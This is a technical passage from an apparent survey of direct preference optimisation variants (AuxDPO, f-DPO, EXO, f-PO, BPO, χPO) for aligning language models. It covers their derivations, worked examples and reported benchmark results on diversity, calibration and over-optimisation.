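Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A wins 73% of them, as its reward implies, and DPO raises $\theta$ until the scores of A and C differ by 1. With a beta of 5, that happens at $\theta=0.2$, where the probabilities are 40% for A, 27% for B and 33% for C. The best answer, B, is now the least likely, and the average reward has dropped to 0.94. If nearly all the comparisons were between A and B instead, DPO would end at $\theta=-0.1$, with B the most likely answer and an average reward of about 1.03. RLHF with an accurate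 reward model ends at about the same $\theta$ regardless of which comparisons are frequent.

The labels in this example are unlimited in number and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the error is not due to overfitting. IPO produces a smaller error of the same kind. When trained on the comparisons between A and C, it stops at $\theta\approx 0.05$, which still has the wrong sign.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds a free number $\delta$ to the score of each answer in the training data. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the model can't express. Without a restriction, they could account for all of it, and the policy would learn nothing. A penalty therefore keeps the sum of $\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the dataset near zero, so that they can't replace a reward that would have changed the policy under RLHF.

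In the example, the restriction forces A and B to have the same $\delta$. The true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 then split into scores of $-0.5$, $0.5$ and 0, which the policy can express, plus extra numbers of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which it can't. The scores correspond to $\theta=-0.1$, the RLHF solution. This works as long as the data contains some comparisons of every pair. The proof relies on an approximation that holds when beta is large and the policy stays near the reference model.

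Gopalan and colleagues trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested them on other material. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO also led in most of their tests of whether a model ranks a good answer above a bad one, although IPO beat it in one test with a 1-billion-parameter model. These gains are large for a change to the loss, but they concern picking the right answer. The study did not compare the quality of the models' free-form writing.

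## The view that other divergences preserve more diversity

IPO, SLiC and the other methods that change the link function keep DPO's score, whose logarithm comes from the reverse KL penalty. A different penalty leads to a different score. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that reverse KL makes a model's answers too much alike. It cites several earlier findings that RLHF reduces variety, including one that RLHF narrows the range of political views a model expresses. The paper's method, f-DPO, lets a developer choose the penalty from a large family and still train on preference pairs with a single loss.

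### Forward and reverse KL

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of the probabilities they give to each answer. With $u = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, it is

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(u)\big],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives reverse KL, and $f(u)=-\log u$ gives forward KL.

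Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and the policy's probability for one of them gradually falls. When it reaches 1%, reverse KL is 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61. At one in a million, they are 0.69 and 6.2. At zero, reverse KL is still 0.69, while forward KL is infinite. Under reverse KL, a policy can therefore drop half of what the reference model would say for a small fixed penalty, which a modest reward can outweigh. Researchers call reverse KL mode-seeking, because it lets a policy concentrate on one peak (or mode) of the distribution, and forward KL mass-covering.

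Other divergences in the family lie between reverse and forward KL. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of both, and in Wang and colleagues' scaling, its penalty for dropping the answer completely is 0.43. The alpha-divergences run from reverse KL at $\alpha=0$ to forward KL at $\alpha=1$.

### From a divergence to a score

Wang and colleagues put $\beta D_f$ in place of the KL penalty and solved for the best policy. The solution has to respect two constraints: the probabilities must add up to one, and none of them can be negative. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the first constraint and a multiplier $\mu(y)\ge 0$ for the second, the best policy satisfies

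$$r(x,y) = \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right) + \lambda - \mu(y), \qquad \mu(y)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)=0.$$

The term $\lambda$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model just as $\log Z$ did. The term $\mu(y)$ varies between answers and would not cancel, but the second equation makes it zero for every answer that keeps some probability. The derivation therefore works if the best policy never reduces an answer's probability to zero.

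This is why Wang and colleagues require $f'$ to be invertible and undefined at zero. For the divergences that qualify, $f'(u)$ falls to minus infinity as $u$ approaches zero, so no finite reward can justify removing the last of an answer's probability. The score is then $\beta f'(u)$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w) - \beta f'(u_l)\big)\Big].$$

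Both KL divergences, the alpha-divergences between those two, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence meet the condition. Total variation fails because its $f'$ takes only two values, $-\tfrac12$ for answers that have become less likely and $+\tfrac12$ for those that have become more likely, so the reward can't be recovered from it.

Pure chi-squared, with $f(u)=(u-1)^2$, fails because $f'(0)$ is finite (it equals $-2$). For the same two 50% answers, with a beta of 0.1 and rewards that differ by 1, the best policy drops the worse answer entirely, and the two scores then differ by only 0.4. Every reward difference above 0.4 leads to this same policy, so the difference can't be recovered from the policy. Adding some reverse KL to the chi-squared penalty solves the problem.

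Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) later found the exact condition in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. For a smooth $f$ whose derivative has a limit at zero, the derivation works if and only if that limit is minus infinity. The function $f$ need not be convex, so designers can pursue other aims, such as keeping the preferred answer's probability from falling.

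### The worked pair under four divergences

In the worked pair, the log-ratios are $-2$ and $-12$ and beta is 0.1. The table leaves out the constant 1 in reverse KL's derivative because it cancels.

| Divergence | $f'(u)$ | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | $\log u$ | −2 | −12 | 1 | 0.313 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | −1.4 | −11.3 | 0.99 | 0.317 |
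| Alpha, $\alpha=0.5$ | $2(1-u^{-1/2})$ | −3.4 | −805 | 80 | practically 0 |
| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | −7.4 | −163,000 | 16,000 | practically 0 |

Forward KL's loss saturates long before this point. If the preferred answer's probability stays the same, the margin reaches 5 once the rejected answer is about 50 times less likely than under the reference model. Over 200 tokens, that is a 2% drop in probability per token. For the same margin, DPO needs a gap of 50 between the log-ratios, which is a factor of about $5\times10^{21}$ between the ratios themselves. A model trained with forward KL therefore stops learning from most pairs while it is still close to where it started.

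These scores also have upper limits. Forward KL's score starts at $-0.1$ and cannot rise above zero, so raising the preferred answer's probability can add at most 0.1 to the margin. Under Jensen-Shannon, the score cannot exceed $\beta\log 2$, or about 0.07. In both cases, a policy can reach a large margin only by making the rejected answer less likely. This may be a drawback, since DPO already tends to make both answers less likely.

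### The evidence on diversity

Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, which Rafailov and colleagues had also used. They measured accuracy by how often the model ranks the preferred answer in a pair first. They sampled 25 answers to each test prompt to measure diversity in three ways. Predictive entropy is higher when the model's text is less predictable, self-BLEU is lower when the answers share fewer phrases, and distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are unique.

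| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Alpha, $\alpha=0.3$ | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| Alpha, $\alpha=0.5$ | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Alpha, $\alpha=0.7$ | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Diversity rises down the table, while accuracy generally falls. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, so the test set probably had 256 pairs. If so, reverse KL beat Jensen-Shannon by one pair, and forward KL was barely better than guessing. GPT-4 also compared the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and preferred Jensen-Shannon to reverse KL.

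Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities when it writes, also makes answers more varied and requires no retraining. At a temperature of 1.4, the reverse KL model's answers were more varied than the forward KL model's at the table's temperature of 1, with a self-BLEU of 0.798 compared with 0.834. But a higher temperature can make answers worse, and Wang and colleagues measured only diversity at 1.4, so the result doesn't show which method gives the better trade-off between diversity and quality.

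A repeat of the experiment suggests where forward KL's diversity comes from. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, trained the same Pythia model on the same dialogues, with a beta of 0.1 throughout. GPT-4 compared the answers with the dataset's preferred answers and with those of the SFT model. (Their entropy figures are on a different scale from those above.)

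| Model | Wins against preferred answers | Wins against SFT model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before preference training | 33.5% | – | 3.51 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.80 |
| f-DPO, Jensen-Shannon | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.72 |
| f-DPO, alpha with $\alpha=0.1$ | 47.5% | 64.0% | 3.13 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.35 |

The forward KL model was nearly as diverse as the SFT model but hardly any better. The simplest explanation is that it kept the SFT model's variety because it learned so little, which is consistent with the early saturation of its loss. The Jensen-Shannon model was slightly less diverse than DPO, the reverse of the original result, possibly because its score changes only half as fast as DPO's near the reference model, so the same beta restrains the policy less. The alpha-divergence at 0.1 is the strongest evidence for the view. It had 12% more entropy than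 DPO and almost the same win rate against the preferred answers, although its win rate against the SFT model was lower.

Each win rate comes from only 100 prompts, so gaps of a few points could easily be chance. Neither comparison includes DPO at a larger beta, which would also have kept the policy closer to the reference model. There is little evidence on larger models. Kim and colleagues tested f-DPO with one divergence, chi-squared, on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. f-DPO's summaries did about as well as DPO's (46% against 47%), with slightly lower entropy.

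### What the calibration theorem bounds

Wang and colleagues also proved that the divergence between two policies limits how much their expected calibration errors can differ. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time, and the expected calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right. For KL, the difference is at most the average of $2\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$ over prompts, so a policy that stays close enough to a well-calibrated reference model must be well calibrated too.

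"Close enough" is a very strict condition, though. A calibration error can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when the divergence is below 1/8. Kruzhilov's DPO run at a beta of 0.01 ended at 0.54 per token, and the total over an answer of hundreds of tokens can be far larger. The theorem also holds for every strictly convex $f$, so it is no reason to prefer one divergence to another. In the accompanying experiment, calibration error grew during training, but less with a larger beta.

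### Whether forward KL really covers more answers

The terms mode-seeking and mass-covering come from a different problem, that of fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If a curve with one hump has to approximate a target with two peaks, reverse KL makes it settle on one peak and forward KL spreads it over both. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, pointed out that this intuition need not carry over to RLHF. A language model is flexible enough to fit both peaks, and the penalty in RLHF competes with a reward. They gave the best policy under a forward KL penalty as

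$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Consider again the three invented answers with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Penalty | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, $\beta=1$ | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Forward KL, $\beta=1$ | 27% | 25% | 48% |
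| Reverse KL, $\beta=0.1$ | under 0.001% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Forward KL, $\beta=0.1$ | 3% | 3% | 94% |

At a beta of 1, forward KL concentrates more on the top answer than reverse KL does. At 0.1, both policies are close to collapse. Forward KL keeps 6% of the probability for the other two answers but splits it equally between the middling answer and the worst one, so this diversity is of little use. GX-Chen and colleagues concluded that coverage depends mainly on beta and on the size of the reward differences relative to the reference probabilities. When two answers have equal rewards, both penalties preserve the reference model's proportions between them, so neither promotes a good answer that the reference model rarely gives.

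The old intuition is partly right when beta is small, because forward KL collapses onto the best option more slowly than reverse KL, although it still collapses. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that under forward KL, the other options' total probability is at most $\beta/\Delta$ times their total under the reference model, where $\Delta$ is the smallest reward gap between the best option and any other. In the example, this limit is 9% and the actual figure is 6%. Halving beta roughly halves the other options' probability under forward KL, whereas under reverse KL it shrinks exponentially.

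Papers on reinforcement learning for problems with checkable answers disagree about which divergence to use. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) recommends forward KL to counter the loss of diversity, but applies it only to prompts that the model already answers almost perfectly. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better for mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

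### EXO and f-PO: the distance to the target

A divergence can also measure how far the policy is from the target $\pi^*$, instead of how far it has moved from the reference model. The RLHF objective has this form, with reverse KL as the divergence. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argued that DPO's loss corresponds to forward KL. A model with unlimited capacity would reach $\pi^*$ under either divergence. But they argued that when a real model can't match $\pi^*$, DPO spreads probability over the region between the peaks of $\pi^*$, where answers may be poor. Their criticism that DPO's policy is too broad is the opposite of the one Wang and colleagues made.

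Their alternative, efficient exact optimization (EXO), minimises the reverse KL divergence. In full it needs several sampled answers per prompt and a reward for each. With preference pairs alone, it compares two small distributions. The policy gives the preferred answer a chance $\sigma(m)$ of winning, and the label gives it $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The loss is

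$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EXO}} = \sigma(m)\log\frac{\sigma(m)}{1-\epsilon} + \sigma(-m)\log\frac{\sigma(-m)}{\epsilon}.$$

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, extended this to any f-divergence between the two distributions, with DPO and EXO as special cases. (They swap the names forward and reverse, so in their terms DPO is the reverse KL case.)

In this pairwise form the loss depends only on the margin $m$, so these methods change only the link function. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the EXO loss has its minimum at a margin of 6.9, and the gradient that widens the margin has size $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,(6.9-m)$. This is 1.7 at a margin of 0, 0.45 at $-3$ and less than 0.001 at $-10$. When there are only two answers to choose from, a mode-seeking loss therefore provides almost no training signal on the pairs that the policy ranks most badly wrong. The Savage loss behaves similarly.

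The reported gains are large but may be due in large part to a weak baseline. On the helpful part of the dialogue data, Han and colleagues reported that Pythia beat the dataset's preferred answers 37% of the time after DPO, 51% after EXO and 56% after f-PO with an alpha-divergence. They took the DPO and EXO figures from Ji and colleagues. When Kim and colleagues trained all the models themselves, DPO won 48.5% of the time and the EXO loss 49.5%. Entropy was much lower with EXO (2.32) than with DPO (2.80).

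Han and colleagues also tested f-PO on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using the score from SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages over tokens. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were 40.3% with DPO, 44.7% with SimPO and 45.3% with f-PO. For a Mistral model, they were 15.1%, 21.5% and 23.7%. Most of f-PO's lead over DPO therefore came from SimPO's score. The f-PO figures are also the best from a range of values of $\alpha$.

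### BPO and the objection that f-DPO moves the target

Kim and colleagues object that f-DPO changes the optimal policy. Their own method, Bregman preference optimization (BPO), keeps DPO's optimum and changes only the route to it. It treats training as an attempt to match two ratios. The policy's odds that the rejected answer wins are $R=e^{-m}$, and the true odds are the chance that people choose that answer divided by the chance that they choose the other. A Bregman divergence measures the mismatch: for a strictly convex function $h$, it is the height of $h$ at the true odds above the tangent line drawn at $R$. Nobody knows the true odds, but when people disagree about a pair it appears in the data in both orders, and this allows the unknown to drop out, much as it does in IPO. The loss for a pair becomes

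$$h'(R)\,R - h(R) - h'(1/R).$$

One choice of $h$ gives the DPO loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Kim and colleagues favour scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), which has a parameter $\lambda$ that controls how much weight goes to pairs the policy already ranks confidently.

The objection is mathematically correct. In the three-answer example, switching from reverse to forward KL at a beta of 1 raised the top answer's share from 34% to 48%. But Wang and colleagues designed f-DPO to change the target because they think the reverse KL target is the wrong one, and keeping DPO's optimum is an advantage only to someone who already wants that optimum.

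The theorem also cannot explain BPO's results. It assumes unlimited model capacity and preference data on every pair, and under those conditions every version of BPO would reach the same policy as DPO, with the same quality and diversity. Any improvement must come from real training not meeting these conditions, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge when they motivate the method.

BPO with DPO's score is also a change of link function. At $\lambda=-0.5$, the setting used for summaries and for the larger models, the SBA loss simplifies to $e^{-m/2}$. This is the exponential loss that Tang and colleagues had already tested and found about as good as the others, but with beta halved. Kim and colleagues add a safeguard that may matter more. In the dialogue experiment, they stop $R$ from falling below 0.01, so pairs with a margin above 4.6 no longer contribute to the gradient, a cutoff that DPO lacks.

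Even so, BPO did well in these tests. On the dialogues, SBA won 57.0% of comparisons against the preferred answers, while DPO won 48.5%, and SBA's entropy was higher, at 3.01 against 2.80. On summaries with GPT-J, SBA won 61% to DPO's 47%, again with higher entropy. Both results come from samples of 100 prompts, but they agree, and none of the f-DPO or f-PO versions in the dialogue test beat DPO on both quality and entropy.

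On Mistral-7B, BPO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 19.1%. Added to SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the win rate from 53.7% to 55.9%. AlpacaEval 2 scores one answer at a time and does not measure diversity, so the evidence that a loss can improve both quality and diversity comes only from the two smaller models.

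## The view that KL regularisation is too weak

Wang and colleagues changed DPO's divergence to keep answers varied, while Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, changed it because they think the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), adds one term to DPO's score. They developed it in response to experiments from 2024 in which models trained with DPO improved briefly and then got worse.

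### Quality that peaks early

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured the problem in RLHF. They let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimised a language model against the second one. They could then track the gold score as optimisation went on. For reinforcement learning, they fitted it with the curve

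$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The curve rises until $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that DPO would behave the same way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this with DPO, IPO and SLiC in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of beta for each loss. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset.

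With all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell, and the curve from RLHF fitted the results well. When beta was small, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Quality started to fall before the model had seen any pair twice, so memorisation of repeated examples can't be the cause. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly during training had a clear relationship with the win rate, so neither gave warning of the decline.

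The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately. IPO drifted less than DPO at the same beta, and the largest model hardly declined when trained with IPO. This only partly supports Azar and colleagues, because this study's version of IPO starts with about twice as much regularisation as DPO at any given beta.

Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Gemma 2 2B on the helpful-and-harmless dialogues. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues later reproduced it in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), using Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries with a gold reward model as judge. At a beta of 0.01, DPO and several variants peaked after training on 30% to 40% of the data. All these models are small by 2026 standards. The decline was milder in the larger Pythia models, so it may be milder still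 in models as large as those that leading developers train.

Rafailov and colleagues blame the loss's failure to control the probability of answers missing from the data, a gap that Azar and colleagues had pointed out. To show this, they used a small network that picks one of three options three times in a row, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained it to imitate three of these sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of the three. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, at betas from 0.01 to 0.5, although the results varied a lot between runs.

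### Coverage and pessimism

Huang and colleagues argue that this failure is not inevitable, because it comes from DPO making poor use of a fixed dataset rather than from the dataset containing too little information. They draw on ideas from offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn good decisions from a fixed record of past ones.

Their central quantity is the coverage coefficient, the policy's average probability ratio to the reference model:

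$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The coefficient equals 1 for the reference model. A policy that always gives the same answer has a coefficient of 2 if the reference model gives that answer half the time, and a coefficient of a million if it gives it one time in a million. The theory assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset, so a high coefficient means the policy gives answers that the data rarely contains.

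The coefficient limits how misleading a learned reward can be. Let $e(y)$ be the error in the learned reward for answer $y$, let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error over the reference model's answers, and write $u$ for the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]} = \sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon.$$

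The first step changes which distribution the average is over, the second is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the third holds because the average of $u^2$ under the reference model is the average of $u$ under the policy. (The full proof uses differences between rewards, since comparisons reveal nothing else.)

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small coverage coefficient. Suppose a policy moves 10% of its probability to an answer that the reference model gives one time in a million. The KL divergence is only about 1.06, which a modest reward can outweigh. But the coverage coefficient is about 10,000, so the error in the learned reward could be 100 times larger under this policy than under the reference model.

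Pessimism means judging each policy by the lowest value that the data leaves plausible. A penalty of $\beta C^\pi$ does this almost exactly, because for any positive $\beta$

$$\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon \;\le\; \beta\,C^\pi + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The left side is the most by which the learned reward can overrate a policy on average. The penalty cancels all of it except the last term, which is the same for every policy. A policy can therefore no longer win by exploiting errors on rare answers. The price is a bias against good policies that the data covers poorly. Let $\pi^\star$ now stand for any policy that a developer would like to match. Up to constant factors, the trained policy falls short of it by at most

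$$\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}}\,\varepsilon \;+\; \beta\,C^{\pi^\star} \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

Only the coverage of $\pi^\star$ appears in this guarantee. Without pessimism, the trained policy's coverage would appear too, and the guarantee would have to allow for the worst case because nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states DPO's guarantee in this form, using the largest coverage coefficient of any policy the model can express, a number that is very large for a language model.

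### The extra term in the score

The coverage coefficient is the chi-squared divergence in another form. With $f(u)=\tfrac12(u-1)^2$, the divergence is $D_{\chi^2}=\tfrac12(C^\pi-1)$, so penalising one penalises the other. Chi-squared alone does not allow a DPO-style loss, so Huang and colleagues add reverse KL:

$$f(u)=\tfrac12(u-1)^2+u\log u, \qquad f'(u)=(u-1)+(\log u+1)=u+\log u.$$

The score is therefore $\beta(u+\log u)$ instead of $\beta\log u$. The method keeps the logistic loss but clips the margin to a fixed range. The weight on the logarithm can be any positive number up to 1 without affecting the theory.

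| Probability compared with the reference model | DPO's score, before beta | χPO's score, before beta |
|---|---|---|
| 163,000 times lower | −12 | −12.0 |
| 7.4 times lower | −2 | −1.9 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 1 |
| 7.4 times higher | 2 | 9.4 |
| 148 times higher | 5 | 153 |

The two scores differ greatly for answers that have become more likely, but hardly at all for answers that have become much less likely. With a beta of 0.1 and a target margin of 3, if the rejected answer's probability stays the same, DPO must make the preferred answer $10^{13}$ times as likely to reach that margin, while χPO must make it only 28 times as likely. If the preferred answer's probability stays the same instead, DPO must lower the rejected answer's log-ratio to $-30$ and χPO to about $-29$.

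The new score also changes the balance of the gradient between the two answers, which a new link function can't do. It multiplies the push on each answer's log-probability by $1+u$, where $u$ is the ratio of the answer's probability under the model to its probability under the reference model. At the start of training, both answers have a ratio of 1, so χPO behaves like DPO with beta doubled. If the preferred answer becomes 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, its push is multiplied by 8.4, while the push on an answer that has almost vanished is multiplied by only slightly more than 1.

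In the worked pair with log-ratios of $-2$ and $-12$, however, χPO's margin is 1.01 and DPO's is 1.00, because the extra term adds almost nothing to the margin once both answers have become less likely.

The effect on the best policy is much larger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and beta is 0.1, the best policy under reverse KL can make an answer up to about 22,000 times more likely. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor. For the three invented answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the mixed penalty at a beta of 0.1 gives probabilities of about 0.003%, 19% and 81%. It therefore puts much less probability on the best answer than reverse KL does and, unlike forward KL, gives nearly all the rest to the second-best answer.

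### What the theorem assumes

For a well-chosen beta, the main theorem of Huang and colleagues says that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average true reward, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can express. A developer needs four times as many comparisons to halve the shortfall. The ideal beta depends on the coverage of $\pi^\star$, which is unknown. A beta proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ can be set without knowing the coverage, but the bound then grows with $C^{\pi^\star}$ instead of its square root.

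The theorem assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that each prompt's pair of answers is sampled from the reference model. It also assumes that the model being trained can express the best policy under the mixed penalty, and that training finds the minimum of the loss. For every policy under consideration, the scores of any two answers may differ by at most $V_{\max}$.

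In practice, the result depends heavily on that last assumption. It limits every probability ratio to roughly $V_{\max}/\beta$, even for answers that nobody compared. The loss cannot enforce this limit on answers outside the dataset. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that restricting a model to such policies may be impractical, since it would mean checking every pair of answers. They also analyse a version of RLHF with a chi-squared penalty that avoids the assumption, but this version needs a separate reward model and a second stage of training.

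The bound is also far too loose to predict anything about a real model. A billion 16-bit parameters make $\log|\Pi|$ about 11 billion. With 93,000 comparisons, the square root is then at least 345, although the shortfall can never exceed $R_{\max}$, which is no larger than $V_{\max}$. Coverage loosens the bound further, because raising each token's probability by 5% makes a 200-token answer about 17,000 times more likely. Bounds of this kind are usually loose for neural networks, and DPO's has the same weakness. The theory is better read as a reason to expect slower degradation from χPO than as a guarantee for any particular model.

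Huang and colleagues also proved that the Bradley-Terry assumption, or something like it, is essential. If preferences can run in a circle, there may be no best answer, so the usual aim is a policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible. The researchers constructed two sets of preferences that no method can reliably tell apart, however many comparisons it receives. Every method misses the aim by a fixed amount on at least one of the two, even though the data covers the ideal policy well, because whether a policy can be beaten depends on its rivals, which the data may not cover. A version of χPO that trains repeatedly against itself has a guarantee for such preferences, but the data must also cover a strong rival to each policy.

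*SquareχPO* (2025) extends the theory in another direction, to corrupted labels and labels under privacy protection.

### The case against DPO plus SFT

Huang and colleagues constructed an example in which DPO does badly, because a loose upper bound alone does not prove that it does. There are four answers and $n$ comparisons. The reference model gives a safe answer half the time, each of two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$, and a useless answer the rest of the time. The safe answer has a reward of 0.5. One rare answer has a reward of 1 and the other has 0, but the model has no initial information about which. There is at least a 6% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the model may then settle on the wrong one.

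With $n=10$ and a beta of 0.1, the wrong guess has these results:

| Policy | Safe answer | Wrongly favoured answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

DPO ends up far worse than the model it started from. A larger beta prevents this in this small case, where DPO's average reward reaches 0.34 at a beta of about 0.55. But as $n$ grows, the gap to the safe answer shrinks much more slowly for DPO than for χPO, even with the best choice of beta.

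In 2024, several research groups proposed a simpler remedy, adding an SFT term to DPO that rewards the policy for keeping the reference model's answers likely. They derived it from a pessimistic objective, which chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that fits the data. To turn this into a simple loss, they had to reverse the order of the two choices, so that the reward function is chosen before the policy. This is valid if the average of any two reward functions the model can express is also one it can express, which is not generally true of neural networks.

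In the example, the SFT term makes no difference because the two rare answers are equally likely under the reference model. The right guess and the wrong guess therefore get the same SFT loss as well as the same DPO loss. Huang and colleagues added a second prompt to the example and proved that no choice of beta or SFT weight solves the problem. The shortfall shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for χPO. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a million to halve a shortfall proportional to $1/\log n$.

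The example is extreme, because the model can express only two reward functions and the wrong one is chosen by chance. It refutes the claim that DPO with an SFT term is safe in general, but it can't show how often the SFT term fails in a real language model or whether the term has other benefits.

### Tests on summaries and dialogues

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries of 512 posts with those in the dataset, and each result is an average of three runs.

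| Beta | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, a beta of 0.05 and one pass, the difference is well within the error. χPO does better when beta is too small or training goes on too long. Its performance still declined after four passes at the larger beta, so it reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it. A developer who can tune beta and stop training at the right time would gain little quality from χPO, but one who can do only a single run would be much better protected against over-optimisation.

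Most of these runs did not use the plain score $u+\log u$. Large probability ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues clipped them. They also ran a small search over using $u$ or its fourth root, and giving the logarithm full weight or a tenth. Their list of settings suggests that only the two-pass runs at a beta of 0.05 used $u$ itself with full weight on the logarithm. The fourth root penalises large ratios less and has a weaker guarantee. DPO had no comparable search, which gives χPO a small advantage, but one far too small to explain a gap of 50 points.

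In an independent summarisation experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, with beta set to 0.01, χPO was the only earlier method that avoided over-optimisation. DPO with an SFT term and DPO with a length penalty both over-optimised. The results for χPO and the SFT term agree with the theory.

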